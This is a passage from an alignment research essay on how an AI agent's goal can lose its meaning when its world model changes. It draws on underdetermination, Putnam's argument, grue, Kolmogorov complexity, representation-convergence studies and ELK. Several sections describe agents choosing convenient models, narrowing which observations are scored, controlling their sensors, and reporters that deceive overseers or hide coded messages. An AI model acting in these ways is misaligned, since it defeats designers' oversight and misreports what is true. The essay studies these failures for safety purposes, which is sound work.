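so the data determine only the product (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b), which is 0.64 here. Model A sets a and b to 0.1, and model B sets a to 0 and b to 0.18. Setting a to 0.05 and b to about 0.144 works just as well. With only two sensors, the agent can therefore slide its hidden fact from the door towards the first reading by any amount it likes, and the score stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell use the extreme case in a proof: either of two observables can always serve as the latent variable that explains the connection between them.

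The improvement requirement blocks a switch from A to B unless B is at least k bits shorter to state, but it doesn't block a choice between them when both are candidates. Suppose the incumbent treats the sensors as two unrelated coin flips, which gives a log loss of 2 bits per day. Models A and B each reduce this by 0.32 bits per day, so on average they pass a margin of 26.6 bits after about 83 days. They pass it on the same day because their log losses are identical on every record. Requiring the candidate to be close to the best known model doesn't help, since the two tie for best and the agent can still pick whichever suits it.

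### Quine's rival theories

Philosophers of science call this problem *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two forms that Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine did not carefully separate. *Holist* underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. A hypothesis makes predictions only in combination with other beliefs, so the error could be in the hypothesis or in any of those beliefs. If the corridor agent unexpectedly reads "neither", for example, it could be wrong about the length of the corridor or about the sensor. *Contrastive* underdetermination arises when the evidence supports rival theories equally, as it does with models A and B.

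Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked when theories that predict the same observations really differ. He called two theories empirically equivalent if they imply the same conditional statements about observations, of the form "in these observable circumstances, this will happen". For example, if we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the new text contradicts the old one but implies the same observations. Quine regarded the two texts as one theory in different wordings, because reinterpreting the two words turns either text into the other. He believed that our theory of the world also has empirically equivalent rivals that we would see no way to reconcile by reinterpreting words, but he offered no general proof.

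Swapping the words, like renumbering the corridor's cells, is harmless if the agent rewords its goal to match. Models A and B are a small example of a harder case, where no exact rewording exists. Restating A in B's terms would require a combination of the two readings that could stand for Z, and that combination would have to differ from the first reading on exactly 10% of days. The four possible pairs of readings have probabilities 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, and no selection of them adds up to 0.10, so nothing in model B corresponds exactly to the door.

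Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example from physics. If we add to Newtonian mechanics a claim about how fast and in what direction the universe as a whole is moving through absolute space, the theory predicts the same observations whatever speed and direction we choose. An agent whose goal is to be at rest in absolute space can therefore adopt the version in which it is already at rest, and its predictions will be as good as before.

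An agent may not be able to discard absolute velocity as surplus and keep only what the rival theories have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that there is no general guarantee of finding a formulation that does this. Even where one exists, removing the surplus may remove the goal. Models A and B, for example, share only a table of four probabilities, which leaves out the door that the goal is about.

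### Putnam and Newman

Hilary Putnam's *model-theoretic argument*, from the late 1970s, reaches a more radical conclusion. It concerns a single theory, and asks what fixes the meaning of the theory's words. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Take a theory that is consistent, agrees with every observation, and implies that there are infinitely many things.
2. Standard theorems of logic guarantee that the theory has a model of any infinite size. A model in this sense is a collection of objects, with an assignment of the theory's words to them that makes every sentence true. If the world contains infinitely many things, one such collection has exactly as many members as the world.
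3. Pair each object in the collection with one thing in the world, and let each word apply to the partners of the objects it applied to before.
4. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

Putnam argued that a theory can stay true when its words are given new referents, even if the words for observations keep their old ones. The truth of the whole theory, observations included, therefore doesn't determine what its other words refer to. An agent could exploit this by adding "the door is always locked" to its theory, letting "the door" refer to a wall, and reinterpreting "sensor error" to fit. It would still predict the same readings.

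Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives another version, which looks stranger but is less dangerous to goals. It changes what nouns refer to, then adjusts the meanings of the other words so that every whole sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Suppose "the diamond" now refers to an egg, and "is on the pedestal" now applies to the egg exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. The two changes cancel, so "The diamond is on the pedestal" is true in the same situations as before. A goal stated as a whole sentence is therefore still met in the same situations.

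Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who held that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science, meaning the pattern of relations between things but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Suppose we claim that some relation arranges four things in a row, as the cells of the corridor are arranged. This is true of any four things, such as a cup, a shoe, a planet and a song, because we can label them 1 to 4 and define a relation that holds between two of them when their labels are consecutive. We can do the same for any structure, provided there are enough things, so we learn only how many things there are from a purely structural claim. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

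Newman's argument explains why de Blanc's translation method works well in the corridor. The method matches structure but doesn't let the agent invent the relations. Two cells are adjacent because pressing the agent's button leads from one to the other, and the sensor readings are also fixed. A cup and a shoe can't stand in for the cells, because pressing the button doesn't lead from the cup to the shoe. The more freely a translation can define its own relations, the closer it comes to Newman's trick. An example is the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which shows that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network.

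### What could fix the meaning, or break the tie

The usual answer to Putnam is that causes fix what words refer to. "Diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds, not eggs, prompted people to use the word. Putnam objected that this is just more theory. If we add "words refer to what causes their use" to the theory, the agent can reinterpret "causes" and "refer" too. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal connection must actually exist, so an interpretation that only makes the sentence about causes true isn't enough. Lewis preferred a different constraint, that words tend to refer to natural categories rather than gerrymandered ones.

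Lewis's distinction has a practical counterpart. Adding the sentence "the goal concerns diamonds" to the agent's theory gives no protection against reinterpretation, because the agent interprets that sentence too. A check outside the agent's control can give some protection, because its effect doesn't depend on how the agent interprets it. The designers still have to know what to check, which may be as hard as the original problem.

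Other replies question whether exact ties last. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), argued from three premises:

- What we can observe depends on current knowledge and instruments.
- A theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how an instrument works, before it predicts any observation.
- Those assumptions change, as scientists reject some and add others.

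The set of observations a theory predicts therefore also changes, so two theories that predict equally well today may not do so later. Laudan and Leplin added that evidence can support a theory without being something the theory predicts. Suppose a factory tests a thousand sensors of the same type on doors whose state it knows, and finds that they misreport 10% of the time. Neither model predicted anything about the factory, but the result clearly favours model A.

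The agent can also try to distinguish the models by acting. Suppose it forces sensor 1 to show "locked". Under model A, sensor 2 still shows "locked" with probability 0.5. Read literally, model B makes that probability 0.82, because its second reading depends on the first. If model A is right, each trial favors it over model B by 0.38 bits on average, which adds up to 26.6 bits in about 70 trials. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ in what they predict after an intervention.

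But model B is easy to repair by redefining its basic variable as what sensor 1 would have shown if nobody had touched it. The repaired model also gives sensor 2 even odds after tampering, but its basic variable still differs from the state of the door on 10% of days. It would need another special rule for how the readings change when someone turns the key. Each repair makes the model longer to state but restores the tie in predictive accuracy.

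So Laudan and Leplin give good reason to expect that many ties will eventually break, but no guarantee that any particular tie will. Their argument also suits scientists better than this agent, because scientists can leave a question open until someone builds a better instrument, while the agent has to act on one reading of its goal in the meantime.

### Reporters that make the labels true

Putnam's argument applies almost directly to the reporters in the vault example, which answer questions by interpreting a predictor's internal calculations. The labelled answers correspond to the theory, the predictor's internal states to the things in the world, and the reporter to the assignment of words to things. Training searches for an assignment that makes the labelled answers true, and many assignments do. One might connect "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, and another to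 some unrelated quantity that happens to fit those answers.

More labels quickly rule out coincidental matches. Suppose the predictor has a million internal yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the diamond, and each has a 50% chance of matching any given label. With 15 labelled cases, about 30 of them match every label by luck. With 40 cases, the chance that even one does is about one in a million. The remaining features match for a reason, such as "the camera will show a diamond", which agrees with the label in every case the humans can label correctly.

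A more flexible reporter can get around even this. It could predict the answer humans would give, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes that answer true. Unlike the human simulator, it does use a dictionary from words to the predictor's states, but it builds a new one for each question, so its answers contain no more information about the diamond than the human simulator's do.

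Rewarding the reporter for saying what is true sets a harder task than translation. If the predictor is wrong about the vault, a good translation repeats the error. A reporter rewarded for truth would have to do its own science to correct it. And an agent that applies its goal to its own model needs to know what "diamond" corresponds to in that model, even when the model is wrong about where the diamond is.

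### Networks with good predictions and unexpected insides

These arguments show that models can predict equally well and mean different things, but not how often this happens. Trained neural networks provide some evidence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new sequences had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

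They then trained the same network further on a small sample of the gravitational forces between planets and their suns. It predicted forces poorly, although a network that had organised its predictions around masses and distances should have learned the force law easily. The researchers searched for a formula to describe its force predictions and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one set, the supposed force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

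Vafa and colleagues also used a world much like the corridor, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put in a row of up to five cells. Each network's top prediction was always a legal move in the five-cell version. To test whether the networks tracked the cells, the researchers gave each cell a random label, trained the network on a few examples, and checked whether different histories that ended in the same cell received the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78. The networks also tended to treat different cells alike when the same moves were legal in both, as they are in all the middle cells. Such a network would contain little that a goal of standing in one particular middle cell could refer to.

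*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and used linear fits to look for physical quantities in its internal state.

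| Past positions available | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two past positions of a planet, the network calculates something like Newton's forces. Given a hundred, it fits an ellipse to the planet's path and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done. It is encouraging that simply limiting the number of positions was enough to produce the Newtonian model. But the Keplerian networks predicted better, because a long history makes them less sensitive to noise. If the goal concerned forces, a rule based on predictive accuracy would choose the model that represents forces less well.

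*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs are effectively identical. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and together the pixels form a picture of a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The other had the same layout but started with random connection strengths, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, the standard method.

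The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry early and uses it throughout, while in the trained network the symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing certain single connections in the bred network adjusts one feature, such as how far the mouth opens, and leaves the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, every such change distorts the picture in a meaningless way. An instruction to open the mouth wider therefore has a clear counterpart only in the bred network, even though the two pictures look the same. Kumar and colleagues don't establish how common this is in large models, and a network that draws a single picture is very different from an agent's world model. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, describes orderly representations as rare among those that solve a given problem.

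In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that a model can't recover the separate factors behind its data from unlabelled examples alone without restrictions on the models or the data. Suppose two independent factors each follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are also independent and follow that curve. A model built on the sum and difference can therefore give every observation the same probability as one built on the original factors. Many later studies have looked for restrictions that rule out such alternatives.

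In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a class of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. Each model represents inputs and possible outputs as vectors and calculates probabilities from how well the vectors match. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, one model's vectors must be a linear transformation of the other's, so the two sets can differ only by stretching, rotating and mixing directions.

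Two models that predict almost equally well can still have very different internal representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation that would be 1 for linearly related vectors never rose above 0.001. They found a milder mismatch in two image classifiers with losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. Both classifiers had only two dimensions for arranging ten kinds of image, which may exaggerate the problem, and in separate experiments wider networks were more alike. Still, any rule with a tolerance accepts near ties, and an agent with finite data can't confirm an exact one.

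### Whether better models converge

Some evidence suggests that good predictors tend to form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide the world up much as adults do. Researchers can also graft parts of one neural network onto another with some success. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow and train on more varied data. If that is right, the rival models above may be possible but rare among good predictors.

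The main evidence comes from comparing image models with language models. Researchers give pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two models have in common. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 picture-caption pairs and found that stronger language models shared more neighbours with image models.

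Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more similar by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs to measure how much agreement arises with no real connection, then required scores to exceed that level. Across 204 pairs of models, one standard measure of overall similarity correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. Models also increasingly share the links in the shortest network that joins all the items. They agree much less about distances, so they converge mainly on which things are related, rather than on how closely.

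The agreement also looks coarser in larger collections. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few items, both models match a car with some other car. With millions, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Part of the shortfall may come from the captions, since *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that using a single caption per scene makes alignment look too low, even if two models represent the scene identically.

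The most relevant comparison for premise 2 is between models that receive the same observations, and the evidence for convergence is stronger there. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind of data remained stable as the collection grew. A picture and its caption contain different information, so disagreement between image and language models needn't mean that two models of the same readings would disagree. However, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure and trained ones only 0.612, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design. The exact gap may not mean much, because Gröger and colleagues found that measure to be unreliable across networks of different sizes.

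If convergence were strong enough, an agent could find the right translation by aligning the two models, without labelled examples. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried this on five datasets, including everyday photographs, environmental sounds and medical scans. It worked only for the photographs. The medical data were the hardest, because what the images and text had in common accounted for the smallest share of the variation. Such cases needed matched examples, though sometimes only a few.

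Most of these studies compare models of fixed pictures, sounds or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions, which are the kind a planning agent uses. Coarse convergence would probably be enough for an agent that has to tell a door from a wall. It would help less if the agent has to distinguish the door being locked from a sensor showing "locked", since the two agree nine days out of ten.

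## Whether shorter descriptions favour the honest reading

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, people usually believe the simpler one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The watch may be right, or it may be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow. We believe it is one o'clock because that explanation is simpler. An agent could break ties the same way, by adopting whichever model and reading of its goal have the shortest description. This protects the goal only if the honest reading is shorter and its length doesn't depend too much on the language the agent uses to describe it.

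### The invariance theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It depends on the programming language. A language is *universal*, in the sense needed here, if it can run any program from any other language once the programmer puts a suitable interpreter in front of it. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the complexities of x in two universal languages. The shortest program for x in language 2, with an interpreter in front, is also a program for x in language 1, so K₁(x) exceeds K₂(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. The *invariance theorem* follows:

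|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. For example, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that a single constant limits the difference between LISP and Python for every string.

This is reassuring for long objects. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* quotes Andrei Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined in practice. But the agent's decisions depend on much smaller numbers. The margin calculated earlier was 26.6 bits, and two readings of a goal may differ by only two or three. Suppose c is 300, and in one language the honest reading takes 120 bits and the convenient reading 150. The theorem allows another language in which the honest reading takes 400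 bits and the convenient one 20.

An agent that may choose its description language can easily give the convenient model a short description. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how. The agent takes any universal language and makes a new one in which the program "1" outputs the convenient model, and "0" followed by an old program does whatever the old program did. The new language is still universal, but the convenient model now takes one bit and everything else takes one bit more than before. If the convenient model used to take 500 bits, no length has changed by more than 499 bits, so the invariance theorem still holds.

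One reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Solomonoff prediction gives each program an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights on the data. Predictions of the next observation eventually converge, even if they are based on different languages. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that no computer can calculate these predictions exactly, and that computable approximations do not always converge.

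Predictively equivalent models raise a more direct problem. If the agent's language makes one such model 10 bits shorter than the other, that model starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. Both models give every record the same probability, so the ratio is still 1,024 after a million readings. A predictor whose language favours the other model by 10 bits keeps the opposite ratio forever, so the two predictors always disagree about the door even though they make the same predictions about every future reading.

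Another reply, in *Realism about the external world* (2026), is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every universal language. This is good practice for proving theorems, but an agent that followed it would never break a tie. The one-bit trick works for any model, so whichever of two models you pick, some language favours it over the other.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 and called it the new riddle of induction. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version in which "grue" means green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue.

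| Hypothesis | With "green" and "blue" as basic words | With "grue" and "bleen" as basic words |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds stay green | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards |
| Emeralds turn blue in 2030 | All emeralds are green before 2030 and blue afterwards | All emeralds are grue |

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language treats as basic. We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need one to define "green". Neth makes the same point about programs. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter in Python than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but a language with different basic operations can make the second program shorter.

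The two hypotheses about emeralds at least predict different observations in 2030, but a grue-like reading of a goal might never be tested this way. Suppose the corridor agent has a basic word for "the right end until noon tomorrow, and the left end after that". Its shortest reading of the goal may then be to stand at whichever end this word refers to. That reading fits everything its designers have asked for so far, and it uses the same five-cell model as the honest reading, so no sensor data will ever count against it.

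Designers can fix the language in advance so that the agent can't invent a word for whatever it finds convenient. Close decisions then depend on which of several reasonable languages the designers chose. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any starting weights express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. The designers also have to fix how the language represents objects. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) notes that changing how quantifiers (words such as "all" and "most") are written as strings of bits can change which of them counts as more complex.

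Fixing the language can still be useful if designers choose it to suit the goal. Giving "door" a short name, for example, makes readings about the door shorter to describe than readings about the sensors. But designers have to choose the names before the ontological crisis, when they may not know which terms they will need if, for instance, they have never heard of protons.

Designers might instead allow only natural categories as basic terms. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, proposes a precise test for this. He starts from an extreme version of the riddle, in which a scientist uses the symbol Ξ for everything a theory asserts and then writes the whole theory as "Ξ = 0". To exclude such tricks, he requires each theory to list some directly measurable quantities that can define all its other measurable ones. A direct measurement must give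 a central value and one unbroken range of error. For example, a thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

Grue fails this test. Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour around midnight as 2030 begins, with a clock that may be a few minutes off. The result is "green". In the other vocabulary, it is "grue if midnight hasn't come yet, and bleen if it has", which covers two separate regions. Treating grue as directly measurable would therefore mean accepting a less precise measurement. The word for the corridor's changing end fails in the same way at noon.

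However, the test doesn't protect the goal of keeping the door locked. The agent reads the sensors directly, so "sensor 1 shows locked" passes easily, while the state of the door is a latent variable. Scorzato restricts only the measurable quantities, not the theoretical ones. The sensor reading is also a natural category, unlike grue, but it isn't the one the designers care about.

### A short description of the wrong thing

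Even in a sensible language that nobody has manipulated, the honest reading may not be shorter. In the two-sensor example, "sensor 1 shows locked" is no longer than "Z is true", where Z is the state of the door. The language needs names for the sensors anyway, because the data consist of their readings. The model without a door needs only two variables and one error rate, while the model with a door needs a third variable. If a preference for simplicity favours either reading of the goal, it is probably the one about the sensor.

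The diamond maximiser shows how a fixed language can preserve a goal's terms and still lose its meaning. If its designers allow only models made of basic atoms, the goal can never become undefined. But the agent can then account for nuclear experiments by adding a special rule to its atomic physics for each surprising result, or by supposing that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating nuclear physics.

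The description with the computer may be shorter, even though the computer seems absurd. The computer acts as the interpreter in the invariance theorem, letting a language of atoms express a nuclear theory with a fixed number of extra bits. Suppose the computer and the nuclear theory together take 20,000 bits, and each experiment would otherwise need a special rule of 50 bits. The two descriptions are equally long after 400 experiments, and the one with the computer is shorter after that. It also predicts the results of new experiments, so it can meet the improvement requirement.

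The agent would then value only diamonds in the world that houses the computer. Its utility function hasn't changed and still returns a number for every state, so nothing alerts the agent or its designers to a problem. If the designers removed the restriction, the agent would leave out the computer and adopt nuclear physics directly, but this would bring back the original ontological crisis.

### Penalties on dishonest reporters

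In the vault example, the honest direct translator and the human simulator, which reports what people would believe, both fit the training data. Christiano and colleagues looked for an internal property, such as length or running time, that designers could penalise to make training prefer the translator. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out this approach.

A penalty on complexity may favour the translator only while the predictor's model is fairly close to a human's. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, while the translator only has to find certain human concepts in the predictor's model. But the simulator stays the same size however strange the predictor becomes, while the translator may keep growing. If the predictor models the world as physical fields, the translator may need layers for atoms, molecules and solid bodies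 before it can count the people in a room. If the simulator takes 10 million bits and each layer adds 3 million to the translator, the translator is shorter with three layers and longer with four.

This suggests that simplicity helps less the more the new model differs from the old one, with a severe ontological crisis as the worst case. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example can't grow without limit, but they think it plausible that translation is already complex for existing neural networks.

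A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. Yet if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, finding the relevant ones may take longer than reasoning as a human would. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because designers might find training questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning but quick to answer by translation. Not every hard question would work, since one that depends on breaking a cipher, for instance, might be too hard for both reporters.

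Designers could also penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the final video. This penalty fails against a skilled thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows either fact will answer before the translator can, and will wrongly report that the diamond is safe.

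In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind this work, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The table describes some proposals from the original report and the contest, each with a reporter or situation that defeats it.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
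|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | The simulator needs only the actions and the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator that recognises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The simulator answers identically whenever the videos are identical | A simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the video |
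| Reward answers that help a second AI system | Honest answers carry useful information | A reporter that hides a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |
| Penalise sudden changes in answers | The simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes just too quick to see | A predictor that stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change, so honest answers also flip |
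| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator may report obvious tampering but miss it in a nearly identical case | A simulator that also works out which answers will look consistent to people |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it | A predictor that adopts a completely new way of modelling the world, for which simulation is simpler than a new translation |

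Another proposal uses description length directly by having a separate model compress the predictor's state into the smallest summary that can still answer a chosen set of questions. The summary is meant to have no room for the details a reporter would need to guess what people will believe. But a very efficient compressor could use the human simulator to estimate how probable people would find each set of answers, then give the most probable sets the shortest codes. It would discard everything in the state that means nothing to people, and copy their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure such a compressor is feasible, because the simplest version would have to list every possible world. It expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate human beliefs in others.

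Researchers are still trying related ideas. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with labels showing how good the oversight is, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. The Alignment Research Center had considered similar proposals and worried that the easiest way to fit the data might be to learn how each level of evaluator produces its judgements. A model that did this would have no reliable answer for a level that never occurred in training.

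Most of these counterexamples assume that the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought several penalties at least reduced the range of cases in which the simulator is favoured over the translator. They were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle, and Paul Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### The debate over automated identification

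*Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses what would follow if a program could find the right reporter by itself. The program would take a predictor and some easy cases that people had labelled correctly, and return a reporter for a yes-or-no question. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

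The designers could add the new case to the easy ones and run the program again. No reporter ever wrongly answers "yes", so a combination of all of them never does either. If the program always finds another useful reporter, the process can stop only when the reporters together cover every case.

Pessimists argue that this is impossible, because how a concept applies to very strange cases depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog seems healthy, but it will starve because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. The labelled cases contain no information about this difference, so it is unclear where the program would get it. The argument is not a proof, and its proponents found no formal contradiction.

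In *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant is more hopeful, replying that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone else has understood. But people have similar brains and senses, so the intended meaning is probably among the simplest candidates for both speaker and listener. An agent with a very different world model may not have that advantage. Another participant warns that strictly requiring simplicity might exclude the honest reporter, which may have to translate from a very large predictor.

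Other replies require less of the reporter. It could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and the agent could choose only plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The agent would then never have to decide whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom was still the same diamond. In many other cases, such as an undetectable theft, the meaning is clear but people can't see what happened. Extending the reporter to these cases may require much less knowledge of human values. But the agent still has to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and the mirror-image dog would look like a clear case of a healthy dog to anyone who didn't know that mirror-image bodies can't digest ordinary food.

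## Which observations should be scored

When two readings of a goal fit the evidence equally well, a preference for short descriptions may favour the wrong one. More evidence would help if it bears on the difference between them. If premise 3 is true, it does, because the scored observations bear on everything the goal is about. Whether premise 3 is true depends on the goal and on who chooses the observations.

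### Sensor readings and what lies behind them

A goal about sensor readings keeps its meaning however the agent's model changes, and it automatically makes premise 3 true. But the agent can meet such a goal by controlling its sensors, as with a delusion box. Controlling the sensors doesn't meet a goal about a latent variable, such as whether a door is locked. However, the readings then leave some doubt about whether the agent has met its goal, and they may not determine what the variable is.

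In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values concern latent variables. People care about more than what they see, including the happiness of strangers they will never meet and whether someone who smiles is really happy. Better instruments would not change this, because people mostly value high-level things, such as trees and other people, which they infer from their senses. Suppose an AI system asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person marks down a world if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses killings that nobody reported. The system could conclude that people mainly want atrocities kept out of the news.

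Wentworth also points out that we usually define a model's accuracy by how well it estimates sense data. For values, the model's estimates of latent variables matter instead, and it is hard to say what makes those estimates accurate when a variable may not correspond to anything real, such as the happiness of ghosts.

Other latent variables do help with prediction. Examining one tree helps you predict a good deal about the next, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern that "tree" refers to. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for things that leave many traces in the readings. The premise also requires the agent to keep those traces in the record.

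### What merging observations can hide

In the earlier example of the door with two sensors, take the honest model to be model A, in which each sensor misreports the door's state 10% of the time. Suppose the agent proposes a convenient rival in which the door is always locked and both sensors show random noise. If model A is true, the rival scores 0.32 bits per day worse than model A on the full record.

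Suppose the agent persuades its designers to score only sensor 1. Both models give "locked" a probability of one half, so their scores will always be equal. The rival model is also shorter to state because it has no error rate, and that might be enough for the agent to adopt it.

This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, which says that no way of processing observations can increase the KL divergence between two distributions over them. For merged observations the proof is short. Let Q and P be the two distributions, and let c stand for a group of outcomes that the agent records as one. Then

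D(Q‖P) = D(Q′‖P′) + Σ Q(c) D(Q(· | c)‖P(· | c)),

where Q′ and P′ are the distributions over groups, and the sum runs over all groups. The last term is the average divergence within groups. It is never negative, so merging can only lose information.

The amount of information lost depends on which outcomes the agent merges. Recording only sensor 1 reduces four possible outcomes to two and loses all 0.32 bits. Recording only whether the sensors agree also reduces four outcomes to two, but it loses nothing, because the two models' predictions differ only in the probability of agreement, which is 0.82 under the honest model and 0.5 under the rival.

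The inequality compares each model with the truth, so it doesn't guarantee that coarse observations preserve the ranking of two false models. In the five-cell corridor, the convenient one-cell model beat the four-cell model by 0.98 bits per crossing. If the designers score only rightward crossings, and record only whether the sensor shows "left end", the four-cell model makes the same predictions as the true model and beats the one-cell model by 0.29 bits per crossing. This coarser record happens to favour the less convenient model, but an agent that can choose what to record could look for a record that favours the convenient one.

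The designers should therefore decide in advance what the record will contain and keep it as detailed as they can. But even with a detailed record of two sensors, they cannot distinguish the honest model from model B, which treats sensor 1's reading as the basic fact.

### Adding a third sensor

Suppose the designers install a third sensor, which also misreports the door 10% of the time. Under the natural extension of model B, sensors 2 and 3 each differ from sensor 1 with probability 0.18, independently of each other, so the two models now make different predictions.

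| Sensors 2 and 3 | Honest model | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both match sensor 1 | 0.73 | 0.672 |
| Exactly one differs from sensor 1 | 0.18 | 0.295 |
| Both differ from sensor 1 | 0.09 | 0.032 |

The last row matters most. When sensor 1 is wrong about the door, the other two are usually right, so they contradict it together. Model B treats these joint contradictions as coincidences and predicts them about a third as often as they happen. If the honest model is true, model B loses 0.09 bits per day on average, or 10 bits in about 110 days. Reaching the 26.6-bit margin calculated earlier takes about 290 days.

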